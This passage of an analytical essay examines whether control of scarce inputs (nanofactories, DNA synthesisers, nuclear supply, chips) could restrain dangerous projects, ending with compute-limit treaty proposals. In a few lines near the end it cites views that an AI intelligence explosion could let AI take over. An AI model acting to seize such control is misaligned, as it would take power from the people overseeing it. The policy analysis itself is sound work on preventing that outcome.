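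The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which came 54 years before the first satellite. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. It also calculated that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving about every five years, factories would work at the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046.

### What laboratories can do now

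Most of the experiments that bear directly on Drexler's proposal come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that employs Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by a CBN researcher, announced the group's first experimental paper in August. The group had previously spent years filing patents instead of publishing. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) followed in December, with a method for pulling a single chosen hydrogen atom off a silicon surface.

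The method reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. CBN's version moves a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with upright molecules. Each molecule serves both as the microscope's tip and as a tool that can add atoms to the chip or remove them.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen positions, as described in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. The tool is a molecule shaped like a small cage on three legs, carrying two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The team first knocked two hydrogen atoms off the chip to create a reactive site, then removed the iodine, lined up the tool and switched off the voltage. They brought the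 chip and tool together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond formed. When they pulled the two apart, the carbon pair stayed on the chip. They used a fresh molecule for the next pair.

They also added a second pair on top of the first, making a chain of four carbon atoms. A sequence of four transfers produced two such chains side by side, with these results:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
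|---|---|---|
| First pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Second pair, beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extending one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extending the other | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. The largest pattern, an X made of nine pairs, has 18 carbon atoms. All of this took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269°C).

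In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed the same tool against bare silicon, without the prepared site. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then changed the tool, mainly by replacing its germanium atom with carbon to strengthen one bond. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, in 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin.

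These results test predictions that Smalley and Drexler made in their 2003 argument. Smalley predicted that pushing molecules together would mostly give the wrong reaction, and on bare silicon it did so almost half the time. Drexler predicted that changing the conditions would fix this, and both changes worked, in a vacuum and without anything like an enzyme. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* argues that the experiments begin to settle whether physics and chemistry permit such control. That seems right, but the list of reliable reactions is still short: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon, and adding carbon to carbon.

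The error rates are also far too high for manufacturing. At 95 per cent success per step, a run of 100 steps would be flawless less than 1 per cent of the time. To have a 50 per cent chance of building a flawless block of a billion atoms, placed two at a time, the error rate would have to be below about one in 700 million per step. Even 163 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. A factory could check its work and repair mistakes, and Blue and colleagues did a simple version of this when they removed stray silicon atoms. Many products could also tolerate some flaws.

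Automation has advanced separately. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes using AI at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports on the laboratory's system for moving individual molecules. Arranging molecules on a metal surface is easier than building a solid part, but an atomically precise factory would need the same kind of automatic control.

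Nobody has yet built a molecular robot arm, a bearing or gear by mechanosynthesis, or a machine that makes its own molecular tools. CBN's chemists make their tools by ordinary synthesis, and each tool delivers one carbon pair. Damian Allis, a CBN chemist, spent more than 22 years on the theory before these results, according to Future Timeline (2026). That history is a reason to expect slow progress, though people alone did most of the work.

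Speed is at least as big a problem as accuracy. Suppose an advanced chip has 100 billion transistors and each takes 1,000 controlled steps. One tool working at one step a second would need about three million years. A million tools each working at a million steps a second, as Drexler proposes, would need 100 seconds. Before tools reach that scale and speed, a slow machine could be useful if it made a master mould that a faster process could use to stamp thousands of copies.

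### Which chokepoints it would remove

If the full proposal worked, machine tools would be the first chokepoint to disappear, because the factory would be a machine tool that could make others. Special alloys would matter much less. Phoenix and Treder expect diamond structures 100 times as strong as steel, and even a tenth of that strength would be enough for most parts. Diamond burns in hot air, so jet engines would need ceramics, but those can also be made of common elements such as silicon, carbon and aluminium.

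Rare-earth magnets are a less obvious case, because atomically precise manufacturing cannot turn carbon into neodymium. But most buyers want the magnets for motors, and a motor can run on electric fields instead. Drexler's designs use motors of this kind, which work especially well at very small sizes. Where a product still needed rare-earth metals, better filters could separate them in far fewer rounds.

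Chip plants would no longer be a chokepoint if an atomically precise factory could place atoms fast enough, because it could make chips without EUV machines or their mirrors. Chips also use only tiny amounts of scarce elements. Someone without access to a chip plant would still need a good chip design, but far more people can design chips than make them.

Control of heavy launch would become less effective because the cargo would be lighter. Metzger and colleagues' plan for a lunar industry starts with 7.7 tonnes of machines. If a 50 kg package could do the same job, sending it to the Moon would require only about 200 kg in low orbit, which Rocket Lab's small Electron rocket can carry. The package would have to include mining, refining and power equipment as well as a factory, so 50 kg may be too little. Holders would still see the launch, but they would have to inspect small satellites as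 carefully as large ones.

| Input | What would replace it or make it cheaper | What could still be scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | The factory itself | Working designs |
| Special alloys | Carbon and ceramic parts | Little |
| Rare-earth magnets | Electrostatic motors, better separation | The metals, for products that need them |
| Advanced chips | Direct placement of atoms | Chip designs |
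| Heavy rockets | Smaller cargo, lighter rockets | Energy for launch |
| Fissile material | Cheaper separation equipment | Uranium and its rare isotope |

### What would stay scarce

An atomically precise factory can rearrange atoms but can't turn one element into another. This hardly matters for most products, because they could be made mainly from carbon, and the air contains about 900 billion tonnes of it that nobody can embargo. Elements such as platinum or uranium would stay rare, although cheap filters could make poor ores and perhaps seawater worth using.

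Isotopes are harder to separate than elements. The two main isotopes of uranium have almost the same chemistry, and their masses differ by little more than 1 per cent, so a tool that recognises atoms by how they bond can't easily tell them apart. An atomically precise factory could not turn other atoms into uranium-235, but it could probably make separation equipment much cheaper. Kemp's research suggests that almost any government can already afford a small enrichment plant, so cheaper equipment might matter most for poorer states and private groups. Export controls on equipment would then do very little, and inspectors would have to rely on accounting for the uranium itself.

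Energy sets a firmer limit on growth. Turning carbon dioxide into solid carbon takes at least 9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, however efficient the machine is. A 20 kg factory that copied itself every hour using this carbon would need at least 180 kilowatts. After 27 doublings, a little over a day, the factories would together need about 24 terawatts, more than the world uses now. Using oil or natural gas as the raw material would save energy, but its supply would then limit growth.

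The factories could make their own solar collectors. Suppose a square metre of collector weighs 100 grams and produces an average of 40 watts over day and night. It could supply the minimum energy needed to make another square metre in about a day, or in ten days if the process wasted nine-tenths of the energy. Doubling would then take days or weeks instead of hours, which is still much faster than conventional robot factories could manage.

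After that, the limit is sunlit land. Matching the world's present energy use at 40 watts per square metre would take roughly the area of Spain. Most countries have enough land for any single project, so sunlight gives holders no more control than electricity does. As good sites filled up, sunlight in space would become more attractive. Atomically precise manufacturing could therefore add to the reasons for a race into space and also remove the means of stopping one.

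Working designs would probably be the last barrier. If production capacity doubled within hours, an outsider would spend nearly all of the replacement time learning how to build the first factory. Holders could keep that knowledge secret for a while, but a complete set of designs is a computer file that anyone with a copy can pass on. AI that could design the factory independently would shorten the delay even without a leak.

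### The fabricator as the chokepoint

If a general-purpose factory made other inputs easy to get, the factory itself might become the chokepoint. Whoever built it first could give everyone a version that won't make forbidden things. Phoenix and Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed a personal nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven. It would need a central controller's permission for each product and would build only designs with a valid cryptographic signature. Opening the case would raise an alarm, and a factory that lost its connection could disable itself permanently.

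Phoenix and Treder would still let users invent things by combining ready-made blocks, each made of about a billion atoms and several times smaller than a bacterium. A block might hold a motor or a computer, but none would contain the tools for building with molecules, so nobody could design a new nanofactory from these blocks. The controller could approve simple designs automatically and send risky ones to human reviewers.

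Phoenix and Treder want the restricted factory to be widely available so that few people have a reason to start a second, independent project. They expect such a project to be much easier than the first and much more dangerous. Selling rare earths cheaply discouraged rival suppliers in a similar way. But access to the restricted factory wouldn't satisfy an outsider whose main aim was to build something on the forbidden list.

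In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that a nanofactory needs no ability to move around, live off natural materials or evolve, so it could not run wild by accident. They considered free-roaming machines that copy themselves unnecessary and argued that governments should prohibit them. These measures offer much less protection against deliberate misuse. Phoenix and Drexler considered weapons the greater danger and thought arms control would have to deal with them.

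Phoenix and Treder acknowledge that anyone who got around the restrictions on the factory could use it to make an unrestricted one and hand out copies. If each factory made one copy an hour, a single unrestricted factory would become more than a million in 20 hours and a billion in 30, given enough material and energy. The holders could disable every factory they had sold, but not the unrestricted ones.

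This requires extremely good security. Suppose a billion households own a restricted factory, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance per year of producing an unrestricted copy. The chance of at least one breach in the first year is about 63 per cent. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent would require an annual risk per factory of about one in 100 billion. In practice the risks would not be independent, because all factories of one model would share the same flaws. The holders could fix a flaw everywhere at once if they found it first.

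Phoenix and Treder thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable" and pointed to smart cards, mobile phones and upcoming technology for protecting digital media. The last example now looks weak, because programmers broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999 and on their high-definition successors within about a year of launch.

It would be safer to sell deliberately incomplete factories, as holders could also do with conventional automation. A few guarded sites would make the billion-atom blocks, and home machines would only be able to join them together. Control would then depend on the home machines lacking the tools to make blocks, rather than on restrictions against using those tools. Every kilogram of product would require a kilogram of blocks, which the holders could count and cut off. Freitas and Merkle call a system "inherently safe" if it depends on outside parts and instructions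 in this way. The arrangement would be less convenient, and it would still fail once an outsider learned to make blocks.

### DNA synthesisers

The benchtop DNA synthesiser, a programmable machine for making molecules, is already on sale. It takes a sequence from a computer and produces the corresponding strands of DNA. Most laboratories still order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check an order before they fill it. As more laboratories buy their own machines, that check has to happen when the machine is sold or in the machine itself.

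The system started in 2009, when several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen customers and compare the sequences they order with those of dangerous organisms. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and extended it to makers of benchtop machines in 2023. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons, also lists some synthesisers.

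In *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), Sarah Carter, Jaime Yassif and Christopher Isaac recommended that manufacturers vet buyers and screen each DNA sequence before a machine makes it. This closely resembles the permission system that Phoenix and Treder proposed for nanofactories 20 years earlier.

People who favour screening disagree about whether to do it on a central server or inside the machine. A central server is easier to update and oversee, and it lets somebody review doubtful requests, but companies don't want to send their secret sequences to an outsider, and some laboratories want to work offline. As a compromise, the non-profit SecureDNA encrypts each sequence so that the server can check it without reading it.

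The other dispute is over whether screening should be compulsory. Screening costs money, and a company that screens carefully can lose business to one that doesn't. The White House tried to counter this in 2024 with a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy DNA and synthesisers only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. This reverses conditional supply, because the leverage comes from the customers' money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024 that also covers benchtop machines, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

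DNA synthesisers should be much easier to control than nanofactories. They make one kind of molecule and need a steady supply of chemicals, often from the manufacturer. They also can't make more synthesisers, so if one escapes control, governments have time to improve the rules. Yet 15 years after the United States first issued screening guidance, it was still rewriting its rules for who must screen. Holders of a nanofactory would need binding rules and working controls before they released the first one, because a single unrestricted nanofactory could make enough copies of itself to outnumber the inspectors within a day.

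## Whether a few suppliers can hold together, and whether that is world government

The holders of any chokepoint can win business by setting looser rules than the others, as DNA suppliers can. Premise 4 requires them not to do this for as long as the restraint has to last. The main nuclear suppliers have managed this fairly well since 1975, even though the two governments that organised them were enemies. But those two governments kept adding to their own arsenals, so the precedent is much better evidence that suppliers can restrain outsiders than that they can restrain everyone, including themselves.

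### Why each holder wants to sell

A holder that refuses a customer loses the sale for certain, but the refusal stops the project only if every other holder refuses too. Suppose a holder would gain $g$ from the sale and lose $h$ if the project went ahead. If there are $n$ holders, and each of the others has an independent chance $q$ of refusing, selling pays when

$$g > h\,q^{\,n-1}$$

Suppose $q$, the chance that each other holder refuses to sell, is 90 per cent. One holder's refusal makes a difference only if all the others refuse too, so the chance that it matters is 90 per cent with two holders, 66 per cent with five and 39 per cent with ten. A sale worth half the harm is therefore a bad deal for a holder when there are five of them, but a good deal when there are ten. Suspicion lowers the chance further. If each of five holders thinks the others are only 50 per cent likely to refuse,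 the chance that its own refusal matters falls from 66 per cent to 6 per cent.

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) draws on archives in several countries to show that nuclear suppliers behaved much like this in the 1950s. Buyers who could choose among suppliers got lower prices, better equipment and looser rules on its use. India was especially good at getting such terms. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic energy commission, visited Moscow in 1955 just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. India also let Western suppliers know about one another's offers, and a British official worried that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans".

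Britain supplied the design for India's first reactor. Canada and the United States supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, and American technology helped India build a plant to separate plutonium. The Americans would have preferred that nobody sell India this technology, but they expected others to sell it and hoped that selling their own would give them some influence.

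A holder's main reason to sell may be strategic rather than financial. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that strategic interests explained sensitive nuclear assistance better than a supplier's economic circumstances did. Governments were more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with them. A holder may therefore sell because the project would harm its rival more than itself, and compensating it for lost sales won't remove that motive.

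### How the nuclear suppliers kept discipline

After India's nuclear test, the United States and the Soviet Union pressed the other main suppliers, including a reluctant France and West Germany, to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members agreed to avoid selling enrichment or plutonium-separation plants to countries that had none, so buyers could no longer play one supplier off against another to get them.

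South Korea was one of the first buyers to face suppliers acting together. The United States got France to give up the sale of a plutonium-separation plant to South Korea in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade with it. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. The suppliers held together because France was compensated for the lost sale and because South Korea needed several of them at once.

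Suppliers' discipline was not perfect. In 1978 a French company sold Romania hot cells (shielded chambers for handling used reactor fuel) at a lower price and with less intrusive inspections than an American firm offered. Romanian scientists used them to extract some plutonium in 1985.

Gheorghe thinks the cartel is a large part of why so few countries have the bomb. The table uses the three phases of the nuclear market that Gheorghe describes in *Market of Doom*, and adds how many new nuclear powers would have emerged in each phase at the 1945–1974 rate.

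| Period | Market | New nuclear powers | Expected at the early rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Competitive | 7 | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Regulated | 2 | 3.7 |
| 1991–2014 | Tightly controlled | 1 | 5.6 |

The first drop could easily be luck. If new nuclear powers appeared at random at the early rate, a 16-year period would have two or fewer about 28 per cent of the time. A 24-year period would have one or none only about 2 per cent of the time, so the later slowdown is probably real. It could still have other causes, such as the most eager countries having already built their bombs. Gheorghe also counts sales of whole plants, while Kemp's centrifuge builders often needed no supplier.

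Gheorghe expects the cartel to weaken as China, Russia and the United States compete more intensely. China already sells nuclear technology to Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, and the cartel's members can't agree whether to admit India.

### Collusion between enemies

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain the superpowers' surprising cooperation. Most countries would give up the bomb if they expected others to do so, but a few would want it anyway, and somebody has to coerce them. Coercion takes resources and annoys allies. If only one superpower did it, the other could take advantage by befriending the countries under pressure, so each needed the other to enforce the rules too. Even together, they could manage this only because most countries complied voluntarily.

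On this account, the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but saw advantages in letting some of their clients have the bomb. They changed their minds when France and China became harder to manage after acquiring nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private and to other countries' disadvantage. Their evidence includes documents from the treaty negotiations and a data set of how both superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. When one superpower pressed a country, the other usually offered it no help or reassurance. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the system substantially reduced proliferation.

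The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their explanation in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Nuti thinks the superpowers came to terms because each could now destroy the other, and because the Soviet Union above all wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. The Soviet Union's treatment of India supports this reading. Soviet officials resented India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968, when it might have encouraged West Germany to stay out. By 1974 West Germany had signed, and the Soviet Union didn't criticise India's nuclear test.

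American discipline lapsed in a similar way. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being", and Pakistan later built the bomb.

Nuti's criticism is more about why the superpowers colluded than whether they did, but the reason greatly affects how long such cooperation can last. If the superpowers cooperated because of circumstances in Europe in the 1960s, holders of another chokepoint can't count on doing the same. The superpowers also made a few exceptions, and even one exception would defeat a ban on irreversible acts.

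The model also assumes two superpowers, and Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia discussed nuclear arms at their first three-way talks on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) suggests the meeting could mark a historic shift or become "a quickly forgotten photo op".

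### Four arrangements

If the holders did stay together, they might amount to a world government. Bostrom's broader concept of a singleton gives three tests: whether there is a single decision-maker at the highest level, whether it could stop every challenger, and whether it controls such things as tax and territory.

These tests matter because Bostrom sees the main danger as a bad singleton with no neighbours to counter it. If one country adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants or provide a model for reformers.

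Whether a single supplier would amount to a world government depends on what it controls. A country that refined all the world's rare earths could cause a lot of trouble, but other countries would still have armies and tax their own citizens. A country that controlled all space launches would come closer, since it would decide who could claim territory in space. The sole owner of a general-purpose atomically precise factory could probably become a singleton, because it could refuse everyone else both weapons and the means to build another factory.

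The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no central agency that can overrule its members, and any member can leave. A supplier cartel would resemble a singleton only if its members could neither leave nor veto its decisions, and if controlling its input let it control everything else.

**Rivals with different inputs.** If a project needs chips from one country and magnets from its rival, either country can block it. Neither is supreme, because each could hurt the other. This arrangement is the furthest from a singleton, unless the rivals make a lasting pact to rule everyone else together.

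**An international authority that owns the input** would be a single decision-maker, but only for one industry. Its members would still tax, govern and fight. It would become a singleton only if it could defeat any member that defied it and extend its powers beyond that industry.

| Arrangement | Single decision-maker? | Could it stop every challenger? | Controls tax and territory? |
|---|---|---|---|
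| One holder | Yes, for the input | Only if challengers need the input | Not with today's inputs |
| Cartel | No | No | No |
| Rivals with different inputs | No | No | No |
| International authority | Yes, for the input | Only with superior force | No |

Conditional supply resembles one of Bostrom's examples, a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough people accept the code, everyone else has a reason to adopt it. But Bostrom would count such a code as a singleton only if it coordinated the behaviour of society as a whole, and a rule against launching probes wouldn't do that.

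### The plan of 1946

Governments came closest to the fourth arrangement in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, asked a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal how the world could control atomic energy. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was the most influential adviser. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, dated 16 March, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make weapons material. Countries could still operate small research reactors and other safe facilities under licence.

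The advisers rejected a ban that relied on inspection alone. If countries owned the dangerous plants, inspectors would have to determine whether each one was secretly being used for weapons. If only the Authority could own them, any other mine or enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great advantage.

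The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

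The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium mines and laboratories while the United States still had the only bombs. If the plan then collapsed, the Americans would have kept both their weapons and what they had learned. The Soviet Union would also have had to trust an authority answerable to the United Nations, where the United States could usually count on a majority.

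Acheson thought Baruch's additions made Soviet acceptance even less likely. The additions may not have changed the outcome, because Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gheorghe blames the failure more on the intense rivalry between the superpowers than on the plan's terms.

The Authority would not have been a singleton, because it would have had no army and no power to tax, and punishing a great power would have meant war between its members. The plan also shows that public ownership still requires those who already have the input to agree to give it up, and the ones who are ahead have the most to lose.

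### Forbidding one thing and ruling

A power to forbid one activity can be much narrower than a power to govern. An authority that stops people from launching self-copying probes doesn't have to decide what they may say, whom they may marry or how much tax they pay. But it could use the threat that enforces the ban to enforce other demands too.

The outsider in the earlier example would accept demands that reduce its benefit by up to 6 units a year. If giving up the forbidden project loses it only 1 unit, the holder could use the remaining 5 units of leverage to demand trade concessions or votes at the United Nations. The temptation to do this grows with the strength of the chokepoint.

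Dividing control between rivals doesn't necessarily protect outsiders. If two rivals control different inputs and an outsider needs both, either rival can threaten the whole 6 units. If they control the same input, competition limits what each can demand, but it also lets the outsider evade the ban by switching suppliers.

Enforcement may also require wide powers. Inspectors looking for a few hundred chips or one small enrichment plant would need access to many buildings that contain nothing banned, and somebody would have to decide which projects the ban covered. Carlsmith worries that many versions of international restraint on AI would concentrate power in this way. A published list of forbidden activities, an expiry date and independent judges would help, but these safeguards would still depend on the holders' willingness to obey them.

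### The truce over chips and rare earths

The United States and China are the best current example of rivals that hold different inputs. On 23 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension of their October 2025 trade truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

China confirmed its side of the truce on 9 November. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists the measures China agreed to keep suspended: an additional 24 per cent tariff, export controls on some critical minerals, restrictions on 27 listings of American companies, special port fees, and sanctions on five American-linked units of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026) reports that the United States extended its suspension of measures against China's maritime industry and of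 the rule that applied export controls to affiliates of listed companies.

These are all trade measures. None limits how many chips either country may use, how large a data centre it may build or what kind of AI it may train. The two governments have discussed a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but separately from the truce. The older American controls on advanced chips stayed in place. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after the two presidents met on 19 November. The next day, *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce.

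Both countries kept building during the truce. Horinger reached its present size in that time. The capacity of the world's largest data centre would have more than tripled in the first year at its usual rate of growth.

Mutual dependence kept the two countries from using their chokepoints and left each freer to pursue the projects that needed the other's inputs. A long reflection requires nearly the opposite. But this case isn't a fair test of whether they could have restrained each other's AI projects, because neither asked the other to stop.

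### Who restrains the holders?

The most serious objection to using a chokepoint to protect a long reflection is that supply control restrains only those who don't already have the input. For example, a launch ban that binds only outsiders would let the chokepoint's holder settle the solar system without competition.

Nuclear weapons show how large the exemption can be. The NPT, which took effect in 1970, commits the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, but the combined US and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 40,000 warheads that year to more than 60,000 in 1986. The two countries' later arms-control agreements limited some weapons, but Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that these negotiations were partly a way to contain challenges to the two countries' joint dominance.

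Defenders of the chokepoint idea can reply that rival holders would restrain one another, because if each needs something from the other, neither can go ahead alone. This could work only if three things are true.

Each side's AI project, not just its economy, must depend on the other's input. Rare earths don't meet this condition, because an AI data centre needs only a few tonnes of magnets. Washington can hold back China's AI industry much more than China can hold back America's.

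The replacement times must also be similar. Suppose one holder needs four years to replace the other's input, and its rival needs twelve. If both stop supplying, they restrain each other for four years, and then only the rival is restrained for the next eight. Mutual restraint lasts only as long as the shorter replacement time, and the holder that can replace the other's input sooner may be willing to cut off supply first.

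Finally, both must prefer that neither goes ahead. If each wants its own project more than it fears the other's, they will trade inputs and continue, as the United States and China are doing. Fear of extinction could change that for superintelligence, but probably not for a race to claim asteroids.

The superpowers met none of these conditions in the nuclear case, since each could make its own weapons material. They limited their arsenals by treaty, and each refrained from attack because it feared retaliation. American allies look more promising in the chip supply chain, because ASML, Zeiss and several Japanese companies make things that American AI developers need. The Netherlands alone couldn't withstand American retaliation. A group of allies might do better, but no such group has tried to limit American computing power.

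A dominant holder could instead promise to restrain itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper identifies two main difficulties. The consequences that deter the United States from breaking a promise today may no longer deter it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. And the people who made the promise may change their minds or lose office.

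They suggest "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the feared act difficult or impossible, instead of relying on the consequences of breaking a promise. They also point out that rivals who are unsure whether the United States could dominate them need less reassurance, and need it only until the balance of power changes. That helps avoid a war over the next decade or two, but a promise to leave the stars alone for 10,000 years would have to survive hundreds of changes of government and probably several changes in who is strongest.

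### The have-nots' complaint

Outsiders also notice that the exemption is unfair. India regarded the safeguards of the 1950s as a way for countries that had nuclear technology to keep down those that didn't. It refused to put the facilities it imported under international inspection and never joined the NPT. The treaty's cut-off date made the complaint easy to understand. As *The Nuclear Club* explains, the official group of nuclear-weapon states closed to new members on 1 January 1967, which left India permanently excluded while China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, was included. After India tested more weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

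The complaint doesn't show that the rule was bad for countries without the bomb. Most of them joined, and *Into the bargain* traces the treaty's origins to a resolution that Ireland proposed in 1958. Such a country may reasonably prefer five nuclear powers to fifty, and it also gets civilian technology in return.

But unfairness makes a ban harder to enforce. In Coe and Vaynman's model, coercing a few countries is practical for holders only because most comply willingly. In the earlier example, a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of twenty determined outsiders gave only a 12 per cent chance of stopping them all. Persuading fifteen of them that the rule is fair would leave five, and the chance of stopping all five would be 59 per cent. Raising the success rate against each of the twenty to 95 per cent would give only a 36 per cent chance of stopping them all.

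A launch ban that exempted its holders would probably create many such outsiders, because they would have to give up a share of the solar system while others took it. They would have much less to complain about if the holders stayed on Earth too, though they might still object that nobody had consulted them.

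## Agreements that use the time a chokepoint buys

Holders who stayed on Earth would still probably lose their chokepoint eventually. Supporters of the idea can accept this and argue more modestly that a chokepoint has to last only until something more durable replaces it.

Larsen and Dean (2026), both members of the AI Futures Project, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies report how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the reports, and use at most 15 per cent of that power to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that starting this in January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the very fast progress they expect once AI does AI research. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they argue that governments should use it to set up a more durable agreement.

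### What has to be true

The argument has four steps:

1. The chokepoint holds back every dangerous project for some years.
2. The holders accept the same restraint.
3. They use those years to build something that works without the chokepoint.
4. It takes over before the chokepoint fails.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer, but doubts it could do so for decades. This is because governments can't easily check whether a rival is secretly developing better algorithms.

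Mutual restraint has some support inside the companies that would have to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. They explained that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. But they asked only for the means to slow down, and employees don't decide what their companies do.

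The difficulty of the third step depends on the purpose of the restraint. If the purpose is to make superintelligence safe, restraint can end once researchers know how to do that. The step is harder if the purpose is a long reflection, because a new form of restraint has to follow the old one, and the new form can't depend on scarce chips or rockets.

The last step is a matter of timing. It works only if

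$$L > w + b$$

where $L$ is how many years the chokepoint has left, $w$ is how long governments take to agree, and $b$ is how long they then need to build the replacement. For example, if a chokepoint has five years left and the replacement takes three to build, governments have less than two years to agree.

### The draft agreement

The most developed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It contains a draft treaty with a commentary. There had been few earlier attempts, though *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also included a draft, based partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

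MIRI's treaty would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train an AI model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Needs approval, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Below $10^{22}$ | No approval needed |

The ban would cover models like DeepSeek-V3, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations and was close to the state of the art in August 2025. People could keep using existing models, but any further training of them would face a stricter limit of $10^{23}$ operations.

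To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to bring every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. MIRI chose this number to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$.

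Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are, because a site the size of Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, would reach the banned level in about three and a half hours at the same efficiency. They would therefore stay at the declared sites, with cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the same results. Limiting the speed of the connections between chips would also help, because training a model requires much faster connections than running one. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

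The agreement uses the chip supply chain as a chokepoint. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but countries outside the agreement normally could not. Even members would find chip-making machines harder to get than chips, because a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

MIRI would also restrict research into better algorithms and chips, because falling compute needs would otherwise undo the limits. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Inspectors would interview some of them and track where they work. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

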